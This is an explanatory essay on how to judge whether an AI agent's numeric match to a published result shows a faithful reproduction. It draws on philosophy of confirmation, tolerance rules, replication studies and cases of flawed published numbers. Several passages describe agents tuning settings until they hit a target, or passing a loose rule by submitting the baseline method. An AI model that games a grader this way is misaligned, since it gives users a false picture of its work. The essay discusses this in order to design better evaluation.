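John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and he argued that those reasons, rather than the timing, make it stronger. Colin Howson, a Bayesian philosopher, also held that how strongly evidence supports a theory doesn't depend on when the evidence became known or whether anyone used it to build the theory. He gave the example of an urn of black and white tickets. If someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and 30% are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though the hypothesis came from those draws.

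This view correctly implies that a reader who knows the two programs are identical should trust them equally. It also implies that the reader should look for problems in the code itself. If the paper doesn't specify the learning rate and ten values are equally plausible, a program that uses one particular value starts with a tenth of the probability that the ten share. Howson would count the penalty for tuning in that starting probability, not in the weight of the match.

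Someone who grades by matching usually has not examined all of the code, so how the agent reached the number is a clue to what the code is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the strong claim that prediction is better in itself from the weak claim that it is a sign of something else that matters. A grader needs only the weak claim, and Roger White, who defends a version of the strong claim, says the weak one "is not controversial".

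In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person about the last toss, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. Similarly, if an agent matches a published number it has never seen, its user has some reason to trust its other results, including those with no published number to compare them with.

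#### Worrall on what the number was needed for

Worrall accepts that fit alone is too easy to achieve. Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes his complaint that people can build any core idea into some system with the right consequences. Worrall's own account divides a theory into a core claim and free parameters, which are quantities the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't fix the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support that wavelength on the assumption that light is a wave, but they don't show that it is one. If the theory with that wavelength then predicts the result of a one-slit experiment, the new result supports the core as well.

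In a reproduction, the paper's stated method corresponds to the core, and the unstated details are the free parameters. Suppose the paper omits the learning rate, and the agent tries values until it matches the paper's 79.5%. The match is evidence for that learning rate if the rest of the code is right, but not for the rest of the code. If the agent keeps that rate and matches the paper's result on another dataset, the second match supports the whole program.

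This seems slightly too strict for reproductions. Many wrong programs could not reach 79.5% at any learning rate, so even a match found by tuning the learning rate rules them out. Tuning one setting raises the chance that unfaithful code will match, but usually not as high as the chance that faithful code will. A match stops being evidence only when the agent has so much freedom that it would reach the number whether or not its code was faithful.

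Under Worrall's account, a match can also count in full when the agent saw the target, as long as the agent didn't need it. For example, the agent may have read the 79.5% in the abstract, but the match still counts in full if the paper states every setting and the agent followed them all. Checking this afterwards requires tracing where each setting came from. Kohler and colleagues avoided the problem by withholding the results. They also had a program scan every file path and web address that the agents opened, and a language model review each run for violations.

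#### Hitchcock and Sober on overfitting

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) argues that accommodation is a problem only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting the random noise in the data as well as the pattern. Since measurements contain noise, a good theory should not fit them perfectly. In the paper's example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds one from all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit if nobody can inspect the theories, but it makes no difference if she and Annie propose the same theory.

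When the theories are open to inspection, Hitchcock and Sober compare them with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log P(data | the model's best-fitting version) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter subtracts one point from the score, so it is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. Adding parameters merely to close small gaps will usually lower the score.

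The formula is for statistical models and cannot score a whole program, but the same reasoning applies. The published 79.5% comes from one seed, so it partly reflects luck. If the original method averages 79.0% over many seeds, an agent that adjusts its settings until they reliably give 79.5% has departed from the method to reproduce that luck. Matching a single number can't reveal this, since adjusting one setting may be enough to hit it. The user could instead let the agent tune on half of the paper's results, freeze the code, and compare its output with the other half. This puts the agent in Penny's position, and it works even when the paper omits so much that some tuning is unavoidable.

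#### Mayo on severe tests

Deborah Mayo's *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008) sets two conditions for a severe test of a hypothesis: the data fit the hypothesis, and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. For a match to meet the second condition, unfaithful code must have been very likely to miss the published number. In the worked example, such code misses 90% of the time without revisions and 40% of the time with them.

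Mayo shows how searching weakens a test. Suppose researchers compare breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 measures and report only the one with a statistically significant difference. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

An agent's repeated attempts work the same way. If unfaithful code has a 10% chance of matching on each attempt, nine independent attempts give it a 61% chance of matching at least once. That is roughly the change from 0.1 to 0.6 in the worked example. Real attempts are not independent, because each version keeps most of the previous one's code, but the agent can see from each miss which way to move the number, so it may need fewer than nine.

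A match can't be judged without knowing how many attempts came before it. Psychologists face a similar problem with unreported analyses, and Daniël Lakens has defended preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) as a way to let others judge how severe a test was. Rubin (2025) disputes that preregistration always helps with this. An agent's complete log makes a match easier to judge because it includes the failed attempts.

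But Mayo accepts some conclusions that were built to fit the data. Someone who measures a desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is about 150 centimetres long has built the conclusion to fit the measurement. A conclusion reached this way always fits, but that is harmless because it is rarely wrong. Similarly, an agent's way of working should be judged by how often it produces a match with unfaithful code, not by how often it produces a match overall.

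Suppose a first run gives 74% when the target is 79.5%. One agent rereads the paper, finds that it forgot to rescale the images, and fixes the mistake. Another tries different image sizes until the result matches. Both use the target to learn that something is wrong, but only the second uses it to choose the correction. The first agent's match is therefore much better evidence of a faithful reproduction. But if that agent stops rereading as soon as the number matches, it will miss any remaining mistakes that leave the result near the target.

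Severity and the likelihood ratio usually agree, but severity depends mainly on how often unfaithful code would match, while the ratio also depends on how often faithful code would. The difference matters for the inflated target. Mayo handles that case by requiring, at minimum, that the data fit the hypothesis, meaning that they are more probable if it is true than if it is false. If faithful code matches 30% of the time and unfaithful code 60%, a match fails this requirement.

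van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, criticise Mayo's approach for neglecting how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. Specific predictions are riskier, and more impressive when they succeed. The claim that faithful code will score between 79% and 80% could easily turn out false, whereas a great many unfaithful programs would score between 70% and 90%.

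## How close must the numbers be?

With a narrower tolerance, fewer unfaithful programs match the published numbers by luck, but faithful programs miss them more often. The size of this trade-off depends on how much results vary within each group.

Suppose the method in the opening example averages 79.5% over many seeds, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that unfaithful programs score anywhere between 70% and 85%, with every value equally likely. If the target is 79.5%, the tolerance has these effects:

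| Tolerance | Faithful runs that match | Unfaithful runs that match | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 points | 8% | 0.7% | 12 |
| ±0.5 points | 68% | 7% | 10 |
| ±1 point | 95% | 13% | 7 |
| ±2 points | almost all | 27% | 3.75 |
| ±5 points | almost all | 67% | 1.5 |

The tightest tolerance effectively requires a run to match the printed figure to one decimal place. A match at this tolerance is slightly stronger evidence of a faithful run than a match at ±0.5 points, but 92% of faithful runs fail, so a miss is almost no evidence that a run was unfaithful. At ±1 point, only 5% of faithful runs fail, compared with 87% of unfaithful ones, so a match and a miss are both informative.

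These figures assume that the results of unfaithful programs are spread widely. If an agent leaves out a component worth 0.3 points, its program averages 79.2%, and 60% of its runs will fall within 0.5 points of the target. The likelihood ratio against this mistake is only about 1.1, and the tightest tolerance raises it only to 1.2. No tolerance can reliably catch the mistake from one run, because its effect is smaller than the ordinary variation between seeds.

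Averaging several runs would help, because the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. If the published figure is also a reliable average, a tolerance of ±0.2 points passes 95% of faithful attempts and 16% of those that omit the component. However, each attempt takes 25 times as much computing.

### Tolerance rules in use

In practice, graders often choose a tolerance without knowing how much the results vary. Suppose a paper reports that its new method scores 79.5% and the standard method 77.5%, an improvement of 2.0 points. This is the average of three runs, whose improvements have a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so the standard error of the average is 0.52 ÷ √3, or 0.3. An agent runs both methods once and gets 78.8% and 77.5%, an improvement of 1.3 points. Whether that is a match depends on the rule:

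| Rule | Improvements that count as a match | Verdict on 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same after rounding | 2.0 | miss |
| Within 15% of the target | 1.7 to 2.3 | miss |
| Within 1.96 standard errors | 1.4 to 2.6 | miss |
| Inside a 95% prediction interval | −0.6 to 4.6 | match |
| Same sign, or same ranking of the two methods | anything above 0 | match |

The verdict also depends on which number the grader compares. The agent's accuracy of 78.8% is within 1% of the published 79.5%, so it passes the 15% rule. The standard method's 77.5% also passes, so an agent could pass by submitting the standard method without ever building the new one.

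Requiring an exact match makes sense when nothing in the calculation is random, as in most reruns of a statistical analysis. Even then, a correct result can fail if the published number was copied incorrectly. Kohler and colleagues used a language model to read the published tables. When they checked 24 tables by hand, they found occasional errors in the second or third decimal place where a table was printed sideways or ran over several pages.

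One study graded its agents' numbers mainly by their percentage difference from the original. A number gets an A if it is within 2%, a B up to 20%, a C up to 40%, a D up to 60%, and an E beyond that or if the sign is wrong. Percentage differences can be misleading near zero, where 0.002 is twice 0.001 even if both effects are negligible. They also depend on how the paper expresses its result. If a paper reports 79.5% accuracy and the reproduction gets 77.5%, the difference is 2.5%, but if the same results are given as error rates of 20.5% and 22.5%, it is almost 10%.

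For regression coefficients, Kohler and colleagues also divided the difference by the published standard error. Over 80% of their best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the original. This tolerance is generous for a reimplementation, because the standard error describes how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, while the agent has the same sample and should get nearly the same coefficient. If the published coefficient is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, a reproduced value of 0.15 passes, although it is 70% too low and would get an E.

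In machine learning the same rule can be too strict. Averaging more runs shrinks the standard error of the published result, but a single new run varies as much as ever, so the result becomes harder to match. In the invented example, where the published result averages three runs, a faithful agent that runs the comparison once would pass about two thirds of the time. If the result averaged 30 runs, the standard error would be about 0.095 and the same agent would pass only 28% of the time.

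CORE-Bench uses a prediction interval for the few answers that vary between runs. This avoids the problem because the interval accounts for variation in the new run. But the interval is very wide when the original experiment had only three runs. In the example, a reproduction would match even if it found the new method 0.5 points worse than the standard one. With 30 runs and the same spread, the interval would narrow to between 0.9 and 3.1 points.

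Agreement in sign is the loosest rule in the table. Kohler and colleagues' three best agents on this measure got the sign right for about 85% to 91% of coefficients, but guessing would get about half right. If faithful code always gives the right sign and unfaithful code does so half the time, one matching sign has a likelihood ratio of only 2. Longer rankings are harder to match by luck, since five methods can be ordered in 120 ways. Sign and ranking are still worth checking because a paper's main claim is often that one thing is larger than another.

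### Seeds, hardware and data splits

To choose a sensible tolerance for a trained model, a grader needs to know how much the same method's results vary from run to run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), a study of programs that learn by trial and error, Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed enough to look like results from different algorithms.

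*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) compared several sources of variation in results. Drawing different training and test data from the same collection generally affected results more than changing the random values from which training starts. An agent that repeats its run with many seeds but always uses the same data split can therefore underestimate how much its result might vary.

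Simple arithmetic shows why the split matters. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 79.5%, its measured accuracy on *n* randomly chosen test images has a standard deviation of

√(0.795 × 0.205 ÷ *n*)

For a classifier with accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.3 points on a test set of 1,000 images and 0.4 points on 10,000. The same classifier's scores on two separate test sets of 1,000 images typically differ by almost 2 points. If the paper uses an official test set, the agent can use the same images, which removes this source of variation. If the paper uses an unpublished split of 1,000 images, a tolerance of ±1 point would fail many agents that reproduced the work faithfully.

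Hardware can change a result even when the seed and data are the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics processors split additions among many small units, and the order can vary with the chip, the software version or even the run. The differences are tiny at first, but training repeats the calculation millions of times and can amplify them enough to produce a different classifier.

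In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies, working for up to 40 hours on each. They called an experiment identical if it gave the original output, and consistent if the output differed but the same analysis led to the same conclusion. For one paper they completed all 46 experiments, of which 37% were identical, 37% were consistent and 26% failed. That paper's success rate would be 37% if only identical results counted, and 74% if consistent results counted too.

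They also found that four studies didn't specify their seeds and four didn't describe how they had split the data. In a statistical model, a missing split description was strongly associated with failure, but missing seeds were not. This fits Bouthillier and colleagues' finding, but the sample was only 22 studies. The comparison is also not quite fair, because Gundersen and colleagues recorded missing seeds as a problem with shared code, and studies with shared code usually succeeded anyway.

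### One hundred psychology replications

Psychologists have argued longest about how to decide whether two results agree. Their best-known project repeated studies with new participants, so its results vary more than they would in a reproduction. But it applied several rules for agreement to the same studies, and graders of reproductions have to choose between much the same rules.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports on 100 studies repeated by the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers. The studies came from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Teams used the original materials where they could, and asked the original authors to review each plan before registering it publicly. They usually repeated the last experiment in a paper and chose one key result in advance. A second analyst then recomputed the results of every replication.

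The Collaboration wrote that no single standard exists for judging a replication, and applied several:

| Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|
| The replication is statistically significant in the original direction | 35 of 97 (36%) |
| The replication's 95% confidence interval contains the original effect | 47% of 95 |
| The replication team judges that the effect replicated | 39 of 100 |
| The original and replication data together give a significant effect | 51 of 75 (68%) |

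The denominators differ because some measures could not be calculated for every study. If all 97 significant original effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 replications should have been significant.

The Collaboration also compared effect sizes by converting them to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. The original effect was larger in 82 of 99 pairs.

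Each yes-or-no measure has a weakness. The significance test treats p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 as opposite outcomes. The replication's confidence interval can contain the original effect merely because the replication was imprecise, even if its estimate is close to zero. The interval can also exclude the original effect when a large, precise replication finds a real but smaller one. The combined analysis includes the original result, so a strong original result can outweigh a replication that found little effect.

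The measures can disagree about the same replication. Suppose the original study found a correlation of 0.40 in 57 people and the replication found 0.20 in 71, which are close to the project's typical values. The replication has a p-value of about 0.09, so it fails the significance test. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.41, which just includes the original 0.40, so it passes the second test. The two studies combined give a correlation of about 0.29, which is clearly significant, so it also passes the third.

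### The dispute over the psychology results

The low success rates led many people to speak of a replication crisis. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that the Collaboration had used the wrong benchmark, because its calculation of how many replications should fail by chance allowed for different participants but not different procedures. In one original study, Israelis imagined the consequences of military service, but in the replication Americans imagined the consequences of a honeymoon.

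To estimate a better benchmark, Gilbert and colleagues used Many Labs, an earlier project in which 36 laboratories each tried to repeat 16 psychology studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original and found that 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval. By this standard, about 34 of the Collaboration's 100 replications should have failed even if every original effect was real.

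They also argued that one replication per study is too few. Many Labs replicated 85% of the original studies when it pooled its laboratories' data, but only 34% of its individual replications produced a result within the original study's confidence interval.

Their last argument was that the changes in procedure had made the replications more likely to fail. The original authors had endorsed 69% of the replication plans in advance. The success rate was 59.7% for endorsed plans and 15.4% for the rest.

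In *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied for the Collaboration that its benchmark had never been the 95% that Gilbert and colleagues attributed to it. Because the replications also had limited samples, the expected rate under sampling error alone was 78.5%. They also argued that Many Labs was a poor guide to the Collaboration's project, because Many Labs results varied most between laboratories for large effects, whereas the Collaboration's failures mostly involved small ones. A similar project, Many Labs 3, pooled its data and still replicated only 30% of its effects.

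Anderson and colleagues noted that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes to procedures that the critics gave as examples, and that a fourth study had replicated successfully despite the change. For 18 of the plans without endorsement, the original authors hadn't responded. Authors who doubted their own findings may also have been less willing to endorse a replication. The Collaboration's ratings of how similar each replication was to its original had almost no correlation (0.015) with statistical success.

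The reply's strongest argument is that if the failures came from random differences between laboratories, replications should have overshot the originals about as often as they fell short. About half of the misses were overshoots in the critics' own Many Labs comparison, but 83% of replications in the Collaboration's project found a smaller effect than the original. A rule that records only whether a result is inside a range discards the direction of the miss.

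Gilbert and colleagues were still right that a tolerance has to allow for every ordinary source of variation, and Anderson and colleagues agreed in their reply that differences between laboratories lower the match rate. They concluded that the data permitted both optimistic and pessimistic readings and that "neither are yet warranted". In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed the concession that pessimism was not yet warranted. Lakens (2016) thought the confidence-interval measure had been a mistake from the start, because there is "no reliable benchmark to compare it against".

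Patil, Peng and Leek proposed a different comparison in *What should researchers expect when they replicate studies?* (2016). They calculated a 95% prediction interval from each original effect, allowing for the sampling error of both studies, and checked whether the replication effect fell inside it. Many more replications were consistent with the originals by this test than by the significance test.

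The typical pair shows why. For an original correlation of 0.40 in 57 people and a replication with 71, the interval is calculated on a transformed scale, where 0.40 becomes 0.424:

0.424 ± 1.96 × √(1/54 + 1/68)

Converted back to correlations, this interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. The replication's 0.20 falls well inside it, but so would almost any positive result. Patil, Peng and Leek recognised that a replication can be consistent with an imprecise original and still reveal little about the size of the effect, or whether it exists. Their analysis is a good way to judge whether the two results conflict, but it does not strengthen the original finding.

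Choosing a measure is still difficult. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate findings from 164 papers and applied 13 measures of success, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Combining the original and new data gave the highest rate. Measures that count both much smaller and much larger effects as failures tended to give the lowest. The replication teams' own verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with statistical significance, so asking for an expert opinion added little. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

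### Numerical checks on the same data

Numbers often differ from the published ones even when analysts use the original data, which adds no new sampling error. Siegel and colleagues collected the results of earlier checks, including two by Hardwicke and colleagues on psychology articles with shared data. Hardwicke's group could not fully reproduce 13 of 35 articles in the 2018 check and found problems in 16 of 25 in the 2021 check.

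The largest recent check was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that also produced Tyner and colleagues' replications. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers from 62 journals and obtained the authors' data for 24% of them. They tested 143 papers, including some whose datasets they rebuilt from public sources.

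A claim counted as precisely reproduced if every statistic checked, such as the sample size, the coefficient and the p-value, was the same as in the paper. It counted as approximately reproduced if every statistic was within 15% of the published value, or within 0.05 for p-values. Otherwise, the claim failed. By this standard, 53.6% of papers were precisely reproducible and 73.5% were at least approximately reproducible.

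How much the looser grade helped depended on what materials the analysts had. The figures for rebuilt datasets and for papers with both data and code come from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones.

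| Materials available | Precise | At least approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Public source data only | 11% | 38% |

The middle row is closest to what an agent does in a reimplementation, because the analysts wrote new code from the paper's description. It covers only about 22 papers, so the percentages are rough, but loosening the rule raised the success rate there by 30 percentage points, compared with 14 for papers with shared code. Exact agreement is reasonable to expect when someone reruns the authors' files. If the analyst has to guess how the authors handled missing answers or defined a variable, a small discrepancy may only mean that the analyst guessed differently from what the authors did.

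The approximate grade can also hide a loss of statistical significance, which readers care about. A p-value of 0.04 could become 0.08 and still pass. Miske and colleagues were also generous when several teams had reproduced the same claim, because they kept the attempt closest to the original. This affected a small share of the claims, but an agent with many attempts could gain much more from such a rule.

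### When analysts make their own choices

Miske and colleagues' analysts were trying to repeat what the original authors had done. Aczel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when analysts choose their own methods, in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, a companion study in SCORE. They selected one claim from each of 100 papers and gave the data for each to at least five independent analysts, who tested the claim however they thought best. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

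Aczel and colleagues compared the results by converting them, where possible, to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. They had decided in advance to count results within 0.05 of the original as the same, and 34% of the results were that close. With a tolerance of 0.20, the share rose to 57%. Every available reanalysis fell within 0.05 of the original in only five of 95 studies.

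The analysts agreed more about the conclusions. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. But the analysts unanimously reached the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the differences. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher were no closer to the original results. Most rated themselves highly, though, which makes the comparison less informative. Problems with the data don't explain the differences either, because Aczel and colleagues had excluded studies whose results they could not reproduce by following the published procedure. Much of the spread therefore probably comes from legitimate choices, though some analysts may have made mistakes.

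An agent reimplementing a paper has less freedom than these analysts, because the paper tells it which method to use. But if the description is vague, the agent has to make some of the same choices, and a grader may want to widen the tolerance to allow for them. The median original effect in Aczel and colleagues' sample was 0.43. A tolerance of 0.20 around that value would accept anything from 0.23 to 0.63, so an effect just over half the published size would count as a match.

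## What if the published number is wrong or lucky?

The published number is at the centre of the tolerance, however the grader sets it. If that number is wrong, a grader using a narrow tolerance fails agents that do the experiment properly and passes agents that repeat the mistake. If the number is the best of many runs, an agent that follows the paper exactly will still usually fall short of it.

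### A tie that always counted as correct

In 2023 Zhiying Jiang and colleagues proposed a simple way to sort texts by topic with gzip, a standard program for compressing files. Gzip replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so two texts that share many phrases compress better together than two that don't. In an example from Jiang's later blog post, *gzip+kNN*, a sentence about a tiny flying robot and a sentence about a swimming medal each compress to 72 bytes. When each is joined to another sentence about a flying robot, the pair with the robot sentence compresses to 122 bytes and the pair with the medal sentence to 130.

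The method turns these lengths into a distance:

distance(x, y) = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Here C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined. To label a new text, the program measures its distance from every labelled text in the training set, finds the *k* nearest, and predicts the most common label among them.

The published accuracies were close to those of BERT, a neural language model with about 110 million adjustable weights, and higher on several datasets. Opitz (2023) reports in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* that the code's GitHub page collected more than 1,500 stars in a few days.

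The problem was how Jiang's team scored ties. The team set *k* to 2, so the two nearest texts either share a label or tie. If one is a business story and the other is about technology, a program has to choose between the labels. The team's code counted the prediction as correct if either label was right, but nobody can apply that rule to a new text without already knowing the answer.

Ken Schutte pointed this out in a blog post. According to *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), another blogger's summary of the affair, Schutte's first objection was that *k* = 2 is an odd choice. Schutte also wrote a new implementation, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, and scored it in several ways. One of the datasets, AG News, has 7,600 test articles in four categories. For every 1,000 of them, the results work out roughly like this:

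- For 790 articles, both neighbours have the right label.
- For 147 articles, one neighbour has the right label and the other doesn't.
- For 63 articles, neither neighbour has the right label.

The original scoring credits 790 + 147 = 937 articles, which gives the published 93.7%. If the program instead picks at random between its neighbours' labels when they differ, it gets about half of the 147 right, and the accuracy is 86.3%. If it always uses the label of the nearest text, the accuracy is 87.6%.

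Schutte ran all 12 of the paper's datasets. Six of them show the pattern, with BERT's accuracy from the original paper for comparison:

| Dataset | Published gzip accuracy | Schutte, original scoring | Schutte, nearest text only | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 93.7% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Yahoo Answers | 63.8% | 62.2% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 52.1% | 48.1% | 36.5% | 74.1% |
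| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 89.1% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 90.6% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 89.7% |

With the original scoring, Schutte's accuracies match the published ones to a tenth of a point on five of the 12 datasets and are within 0.2 points on four more. Using only the nearest text lowers accuracy on all 12 datasets, by up to 13.7 points.

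The mistake also changes the ranking. In the paper, gzip beats BERT on the three African-language datasets in the table, but it loses on all three when it must predict a single label. BERT already predicts a single label, so the lenient scoring of ties could not raise its score.

Suppose a grader gives an agent the target of 93.7% and a tolerance of one point. An agent that scores its predictions in the ordinary way gets 86% or 88% and fails, while an agent that copies the original scoring passes. The gap can't be due to bad luck, because the method has no random training. If the grader widens the tolerance to 15% of the target, as Miske and colleagues did for social science results, both agents pass, and the grader can no longer tell from the grade which scoring an agent used.

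It is less clear which agent is faithful. Jiang denies that the scoring was a bug and points out that it was disclosed in an appendix. There, the team says it reports the maximum possible accuracy, which readers could easily take to mean the best of several experiments. In the post, Jiang explains that this is an upper bound, the accuracy of a program that guesses every tie correctly. Jiang also gives reasons for the choice of *k* and the way ties were scored. In the smallest experiments each category had only five labelled texts, and a common rule of thumb sets *k* to the square root of the number of examples, which is about 2. Breaking ties at random would have made the results less stable, and repeating each of the 85 small experiments five times would have meant 425 runs.

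These reasons are understandable, and an agent that read the appendix carefully could defend copying the rule, but a user still would not get 93.7% accuracy. Jiang accepts that comparing only the upper bound with other methods was unfair, and published new results with random tie-breaking. With five examples per category, gzip still beat every other method in the paper on four of the five non-English datasets, but with the full training data it came first on only one.

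### Three faults in a spreadsheet

A wrong published number can also make a correct reproduction look like a mistake. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that when a rich country's public debt exceeded 90% of its GDP, its economy shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to get this result. Robert Pollin, one of his professors, at first assumed Herndon was wrong, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Herndon found the explanation only after Reinhart and Rogoff shared their spreadsheets.

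In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) calculated a corrected average growth rate of 2.2%, using data for 20 countries from 1946 to 2009. The World Economic Forum's guide attributes the mistake to a basic Excel error, but Herndon and colleagues found that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out available data, made coding errors and weighted the figures inappropriately.

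The least obvious issue is the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth over each country's high-debt years, then averaged the countries. Britain spent 19 years above the debt threshold and grew by an average of 2.4% a year, while New Zealand's figure of −7.6% came from a single year. Averaging the two countries gives −2.6%, but averaging all 20 years gives +1.9%.

An agent that reran the spreadsheet would match the −0.1%, while one that properly rebuilt the analysis from the historical data would miss it, as Herndon did. Pollin first assumed the mistake was Herndon's, which was reasonable because students make more mistakes than eminent economists, but he could change his mind when Herndon produced evidence. A grading program with −0.1% as its target would keep marking the correct answer wrong whatever evidence the agent produced.

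### Leakage

The gzip results had another fault, which correct scoring does not remove. Schutte found that 631 of the 698 distinct articles in the Kirundi test set, or 90.4%, were also in the training set. For the Filipino dataset, the overlap was 100%. The nearest neighbour of a duplicated text is usually its own copy, which already has the right label. Opitz noticed that the Filipino training and test sets appeared identical, and put that dataset's results in brackets. The cause was a bug in the data-loading script, which a maintainer confirmed in selfhwa's Hugging Face discussion, *Test data split maybe wrong?*. After the fix, Jiang described gzip's performance on the Filipino data as bad.

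This is a case of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answers that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship won't exist in new data, so the measured accuracy is usually too high. They describe eight types, which fall into three groups:

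- **Poor separation of training and test data.** Researchers test on the training data, leave duplicates in both sets, or use the whole dataset to decide which variables the model should see.
- **Inputs that the model should not have.** One study used blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure. A patient who takes them almost certainly has the condition.
- **Test data that don't suit the claim.** Researchers claim that a model works on new patients, but test it on further samples from patients in the training data.

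Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. Their 2023 article counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They updated the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page in May 2024, and it has 648 papers in 30 fields. They suggest in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that even this is a vast underestimate.

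The total can't be turned into a rate because the reviews cover very different samples. One review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 papers. The total is also probably too low, because most of the reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code for mistakes.

#### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Four of the 12 papers they reviewed had leakage errors, and these were the four that claimed a large advantage for complex models. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

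In one of the four papers, Muchlinski and colleagues had filled gaps in the training and test data together, which can leak the answer to the prediction model. Suppose a country's growth rate is missing for a year in the test set. A program fills the gap using similar rows from the full dataset. If the data it uses include which years had wars, it may fill a war year with a growth rate typical of wars. The model then receives a growth rate that already hints at whether there was a war.

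Two of the other papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, incorrectly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. In the fourth, Kaufman and colleagues used proxies for the outcome as inputs.

Rerunning the code from these papers on the same data would reproduce the inflated scores, since the leak is in the files. An agent that wrote its own prediction model but started from the papers' prepared data would inherit the leak, much as the two papers with the reused dataset did. Only an agent that prepared the raw data correctly would avoid the leak, and it would then fail to match the published scores. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in the 2022 preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that none of the four errors could be caught by reading the papers.

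For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the researchers analysed the data correctly. Their definition is better than computational reproducibility for deciding whether to believe a paper, but a grader of agents needs to judge the agent's rerun separately from the paper's analysis. If an agent reruns code with data leakage and gets the published score, it has done its job correctly, and the error is in the paper.

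The four papers aren't evidence that complex models predict civil wars better, but correcting the leak doesn't prove the opposite. Complex models may still predict them better with other data.

Some leaks are easy to measure. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2026) reports a test of HiSup, a published model that traces outlines in aerial images. The researchers split its test images into exact duplicates of training images and images the model had never seen. HiSup did much better on the duplicates, so its published score was inflated. An agent that reproduces a published score could run the same comparison with little extra work, because it already has the predictions and only has to score the two groups separately.

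### The best of ten runs

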